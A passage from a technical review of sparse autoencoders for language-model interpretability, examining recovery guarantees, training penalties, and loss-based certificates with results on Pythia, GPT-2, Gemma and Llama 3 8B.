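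Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue is 0.46 for every union. The two-code bound then depends on the reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues scale each activation to length 1 and report the average of ‖x − x̂‖². If they had divided by the number of dimensions, an error of 0.166 would mean a total squared error of 127, far worse than returning zero. The TopK SAE's error therefore has a typical length of √0.166, or 0.41, and two codes that fit equally well can differ by up to

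2 × 0.41/√0.46 ≈ 1.2

With nearly perpendicular atoms, the whole code has a length of about 1, so the bound is vacuous. The iSAE's slightly larger error gives a bound of about 1.25. A squared error of 0.001, as on the synthetic data, would reduce the bound to about 0.1, which would be informative.

### The theorem's requirements at this scale

The full theorem needs an even smaller error, because the two SAEs also have different dictionaries. The constant ζ is unknown, but it has an upper limit. If activations have length at most 1, no code is longer than about 1/√(1 − δ), and ζ cannot exceed the length of the longest code. Even with this most favourable ζ and with δ = 0, the condition on ρ requires

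ε ≤ about 1/(24√k)

For k = 40 this is 0.0066, while the errors on Pythia-160M are about 60 times as large. The multi-step SAE on random synthetic data has a typical error of about 0.03, which also fails the requirement, so the theorem doesn't explain why its runs agreed almost perfectly.

The proof includes a formula for a guaranteed lower bound on ζ, but the formula has to allow for every possible support in the second SAE. For k = 40, the bound is at most about 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. Real codes are probably far more varied than this worst case. To measure ζ directly, however, a user would need groups of 40 inputs that have the same 40 active atoms in the first SAE and also share a support in the second. Such groups may be very hard to find even in a large sample.

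The theorem also requires its conditions to hold for almost every input, but a user can only test a sample. If a million random pairs of inputs all pass the eigenvalue test, the user can be 95 per cent confident that at most about three pairs in a million would fail. A billion tokens form 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, however, so more than a trillion could still fail. The average reconstruction error has the same weakness, because the error on some inputs may be much larger than the average.

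Even a perfect test on unlimited data would cover only the supports that the encoder produces. In the dog example, the SAE with a₁ and a₃ uses one atom at a time, so the only union with two atoms is a₁ and a₃, which gives δ = 0.71. If the features vary in strength but remain equally strong on border collies, this SAE satisfies every condition of the theorem with no reconstruction error. The theorem then correctly implies that any other SAE that meets the same conditions has the same two atoms, but one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't include the true code for a border collie, because that code uses two atoms.

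Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs satisfying the aRIP may not recover the true features, and that agreement between training runs may not extend to other kinds of data. If their condition used eigenvalues instead of the average, it could still provide a limited certificate that bounds, for a given dictionary and pair of supports, how far apart two codes can be if both fit the activation within ε. This check is sound and fast, but it is useful only when the reconstruction error is much smaller than in these SAEs.

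### Training models to satisfy the condition

The aRIP penalty adds negligible computation to ordinary training, while the multi-step encoder lengthens training by 10 to 15 per cent. For each input, Nelson and colleagues take the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs, including the 40 that TopK would discard, because these are likely to overlap with the active ones. They multiply the matrix of inner products between these atoms by a random vector and penalise the squared length of the result. On average, this penalises the sum of the matrix's squared eigenvalues without computing them.

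A penalty can also make the learned dictionary less accurate if the network's real features overlap. In a second synthetic experiment, Nelson and colleagues grouped the true features into clusters of similar directions. The aRIP estimate was 0.229 for AbsTopK, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.095 for the one-pass iSAE, slightly below the value for random directions. The multi-step SAE, trained with the same penalty, had an estimate of 0.230, a much lower reconstruction error and far more agreement between runs. This suggests that the true dictionary has a value near 0.23 and that the one-pass iSAE satisfied the condition better by learning atoms that were too far apart.

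To select for agreement directly, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Further training moved some atoms towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that minimising the loss doesn't always lead to stable atoms. This selection removes atoms that depend on the random seed, but it keeps any mistake that most runs share, such as an absorbed feature.

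Miller and co-authors (2026) change the language model instead of only the SAE, fine-tuning it with an orthogonality constraint. In principle, this could reduce the overlap between the features themselves, which no change to the SAE can do, but the Welch bound limits how small the overlap can become. Any guarantee would also apply only to the fine-tuned model. To draw conclusions about the original model, a user would need evidence that fine-tuning preserved its features, and similar predictions from the two models would not be enough.

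## Certificates for a model's predictions instead of its features (2026)

Recovery guarantees depend on true codes that nobody can observe, or on reconstruction errors far smaller than those of current SAEs. A model's predictions are easier to check because anyone with the model and some text can measure them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore certify the more limited property that the model still predicts text better than a uniform guess when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer.

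### Splitting the loss into measurable parts

Let M be the original model. The proxy is M, except that the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x at one layer. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. R is the average loss per token over all text of the relevant kind.

This loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Every loss then lies in an interval of width Δ = log₂(1 + V), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, Δ is about 17 bits.

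They also run the SAE on separate calibration text and collect every atom it uses in a pool. A second proxy, the pooled proxy, can use only these atoms. Let η be the mismatch rate, the share of new sequences for which the SAE selects an atom outside the pool. On all other sequences the two proxies are identical, and on these their losses differ by at most Δ, so

R(proxy) ≤ R(pooled proxy) + Δη

On any sequence, the original model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. If g is the average of this difference, called the loss gap, then

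R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + g ≤ R(pooled proxy) + g + Δη

These are averages over all possible text, but a user has only N sequences. By Hoeffding's inequality, for N independent values in an interval of width Δ, the probability that the sample average is more than t below the true average is at most exp(−2Nt²/Δ²). Setting this bound to δ/3 gives a margin of t = Δ√(ln(3/δ)/(2N)).

The certificate adds this margin twice, once for the pooled proxy's loss and once for Δη. It adds a slightly larger margin for the loss gap, with ln(6/δ) in place of ln(3/δ), because the proof uses a two-sided version of the inequality there. The whole bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

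### The bound for Llama 3 8B

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B on 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from ordinary web text, with 64 active atoms per token and δ = 0.05. The pooled proxy had a loss of 6.206 bits and the loss gap was 0.915. The mismatch rate was 0.29 per cent, which adds 0.049 bits, and the three margins add 0.748:

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

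The certificate is non-vacuous by the paper's standard because it is below the 16.97-bit loss of a uniform guess. The original model's measured loss was 5.29 bits, and the proxy's was about 0.92 bits higher. That difference is almost exactly the loss gap, so the certificate in effect includes the loss added by the SAE twice.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model's loss gives a bound of 5.50 bits, without any SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this bound is tighter, but they use the looser one to test whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to support a bound on the original model.

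### Results for three models

The paper also gives a stricter version that holds for every pool of the same size at once. If the dictionary has K atoms and the pool has P, the stricter version adds the logarithm of the number of possible pools, ln(K!/(P!(K − P)!)), to ln(3/δ) in the first margin. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that this addition is unnecessary when the pool comes from separate text, and include it as a stress test. The table shows all the bounds, in bits, at the first tested sample size where the stricter version was better than a uniform guess.

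| Model | Sequences | Uniform guess | Direct bound | SAE certificate | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 15.62 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 17.97 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,008 | 16.97 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 |

The ordinary certificate needs much less text. If the measured averages stayed the same, it would beat a uniform guess after about 50 to 75 sequences for each model. An SAE that does moderate damage can therefore pass the test easily.

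### Differences between layers

In Llama 3 8B, the result depends strongly on the layer. The fifth column shows the value that the bound approaches as the evaluation text grows and the pool stays the same. The last column shows how often the model and the proxy without a pool restriction ranked the same token first.

| Layer | Pooled proxy's loss | Loss gap | Mismatch rate | Bound with unlimited text | Same top token |
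|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67% |

The first four layers stay above the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess no matter how much evaluation text is available. Layer 16 fails only because of its mismatch rate, so a larger calibration set might let it pass.

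Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also followed the SAE's error through the later layers of the network. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while those introduced from layer 24 onwards started small and hardly grew. GPT-2 Small showed much less variation between layers.

The evaluation may exaggerate the damage in Llama because the tests allowed only 64 atoms per token, while Llama's SAEs normally use 192. At layer 30, the stricter version needed about 1,000 sequences to pass with 128 atoms and about 774,000 with 16.

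### What a passing certificate leaves open

Beating a uniform guess is a low standard, which layer 20 meets even though the proxy's top token differed from the model's on nearly two thirds of tokens. A bound on the loss gap alone would be a more useful measure of fidelity. At layer 30, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to about 1.12 bits with 95 per cent probability. Even a gap of zero would not guarantee identical predictions, because two models can assign the same probability to the correct token and different probabilities to all the others.

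The proof doesn't use the sparsity of the codes or the directions of the atoms, so it would also work for a function that copies the activation unchanged. That function would have no loss gap, so it would get an excellent certificate without identifying any features.

The same problem arises in the dog example, where the absorbing SAE and an SAE with the two true atoms both reconstruct every activation exactly. If both were possible at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, each would leave the loss at 5.29 bits. With all atoms in the pool, both would get a certificate of 5.29 + 0.75 = 6.04 bits, even though the absorbing SAE has a wrong atom and misses "dog" on every border collie.

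An SAE can also lose many atoms with little effect on the predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every atom that occurred fewer than 50 times in the 2.24 million calibration tokens, about 17,000 of the 131,072 in the dictionary. The pooled proxy's loss changed by only about 0.0001 bits. The certificate rose to 22.9 bits, but only because 89 per cent of sequences needed a removed atom and the formula adds the maximum possible loss difference for each such sequence. Comparing the original model directly with the pooled proxy would avoid this increase, but the resulting certificate would probably hardly change when these atoms were removed.

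Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern for Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE trained on the least data shared few atoms with the reference SAE but preserved the model's predictions nearly as well. The two SAEs also had similar scores for detecting a concept from a single atom. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests a possible reason. An SAE's loss levels off early in training, while the atoms are still near their random starting directions, so small adjustments to the atoms may be enough to reconstruct activations well.

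In another test, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept each code's coefficients but assigned them to different atoms. The loss gap rose sharply in all three models, so the reconstruction depends on matching each coefficient to the right learned atom. However, they point out that a dictionary of uninterpretable atoms could behave the same way.

### Sparse Semantic Dimension

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), contains an earlier form of the stricter bound. It replaces the exact number of pools with the upper limit P ln(eK/P), which they call the Sparse Semantic Dimension. They propose that this quantity, rather than the number of parameters, explains why language models predict new text well.

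In the experiments, however, the dimension is almost equal to the size of the dictionary. The pool for Gemma-2B contained 15,985 of 16,384 atoms, which gives a dimension of 16,379. The pool for GPT-2 Small contained 24,390 of 24,576 atoms, which gives 24,575. The formula is a poor approximation when the pool contains nearly every atom. For Gemma-2B, the exact logarithm is only about 1,900. The overestimate largely explains why the earlier bound needed about 28,000 sequences for Gemma-2B and 55,000 for GPT-2 Small, while the later one needed a few thousand.

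Gemma-2B's number is lower partly because its SAE has a third fewer atoms, which lowers the penalty, and because its larger vocabulary makes a uniform guess easier to beat. The earlier paper takes the lower number as evidence that larger models have more compressible representations. With the exact count, GPT-2 Small needs less text than Gemma-2B. The later paper warns against drawing conclusions about model size, because the SAEs and layers also differ.

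Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also suggest using the number of active atoms, without a TopK limit, as a warning of unusual input. On random tokens, the average number rose from 52 to 79 in GPT-2 Small and from 60 to 78 in Gemma-2B. But their example threshold of 500 would not work well. The highest count for GPT-2 Small was 419, and an average of 78 means that at most a sixth of Gemma-2B's random inputs could exceed 500.

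### Preserving linear readouts

Some users want to train classifiers on the reconstructions, so they need information to remain readable even if the model does not use it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) trains SAEs for this purpose. "Decoder" here means a linear readout fitted to the activations, not the part of the SAE that produces x̂.

The method takes a group of activations and assigns a target value to each. It uses ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to fit one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions. The distortion is the squared difference between the two readouts' predictions. Training minimises the usual reconstruction error plus a multiple of the average distortion over many random targets.

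In one of Deshpande's examples, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction lengthens the first to (1.5, 0), and another lengthens the second to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one atom per activation. But for a readout trained to output 1 on the first activation and 0 on the second, the first reconstruction raises the prediction on the first activation from 0.50 to 0.69, while the second changes neither prediction. Reconstruction error and sparsity therefore don't determine whether a readout's predictions are preserved.

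The guarantee covers a family of targets that the user chooses in advance. Let Σ be a matrix that describes how much weight each target direction gets, and let D² be the total weighted distortion. For any target y in the family,

squared change in the predictions ≤ D² · yᵀΣ⁻¹y

If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. With equal weights, the squared change for any target of length one is at most D². A user can compute everything in this bound, but Deshpande notes that it applies only to the activations in the group, not to new ones.

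On GPT-2 Small, three SAEs trained this way had 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less distortion on held-out activations than ordinary SAEs with almost the same reconstruction error. They also preserved the model's predictions on ordinary text slightly better. However, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task where the model had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. In a single comparison on Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five atoms did slightly worse with the new SAE.

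An SAE can preserve every readout without recovering the atoms. Deshpande proves that the distortion is zero whenever the reconstructions are a rotated copy of the activations, since a new readout can undo the rotation. Every atom could then point in the wrong direction, which is one reason to keep the ordinary reconstruction error in the loss. Including that error doesn't prevent absorption, because the SAE in the dog example has no distortion and no reconstruction error.

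### The case for measurable guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate needs only a fixed model and SAE, a bounded loss, and independent sequences from the kind of text where the result will apply. Unlike the recovery theorems, it doesn't require the user to assume a number of true features or a limit on the noise. By contrast, even the approximate RIP gives a guarantee only when combined with conditions on the codes that are very hard to measure.

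The separate terms also help to locate a problem. With 280,000 calibration tokens, the Llama certificate at layer 30 was 12.05 bits and the mismatch rate was 25 per cent. With eight times as much calibration text, the certificate fell to 7.92 bits and the mismatch rate to 0.3 per cent. The proxy's loss barely changed, so the problem was the small calibration pool, not the reconstruction.

The pooled proxy also tended to do better on other tasks at layers with better certificates. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts, its accuracy was 36 percentage points below the original model's at layer 4, but only 5 points below at layer 30. The certificate has to be recomputed for other kinds of text. It remained non-vacuous when random tokens replaced 15 per cent of the input, but became vacuous when the whole input was random.

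A poor result can also count against a claim of complete feature recovery. If an SAE had the right atoms and codes, and the model didn't use the remaining noise, replacing the activation would hardly change the predictions. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the proxy's top-ranked token almost never matched the original model's, so at least one of these conditions fails for that SAE when it uses 64 atoms.
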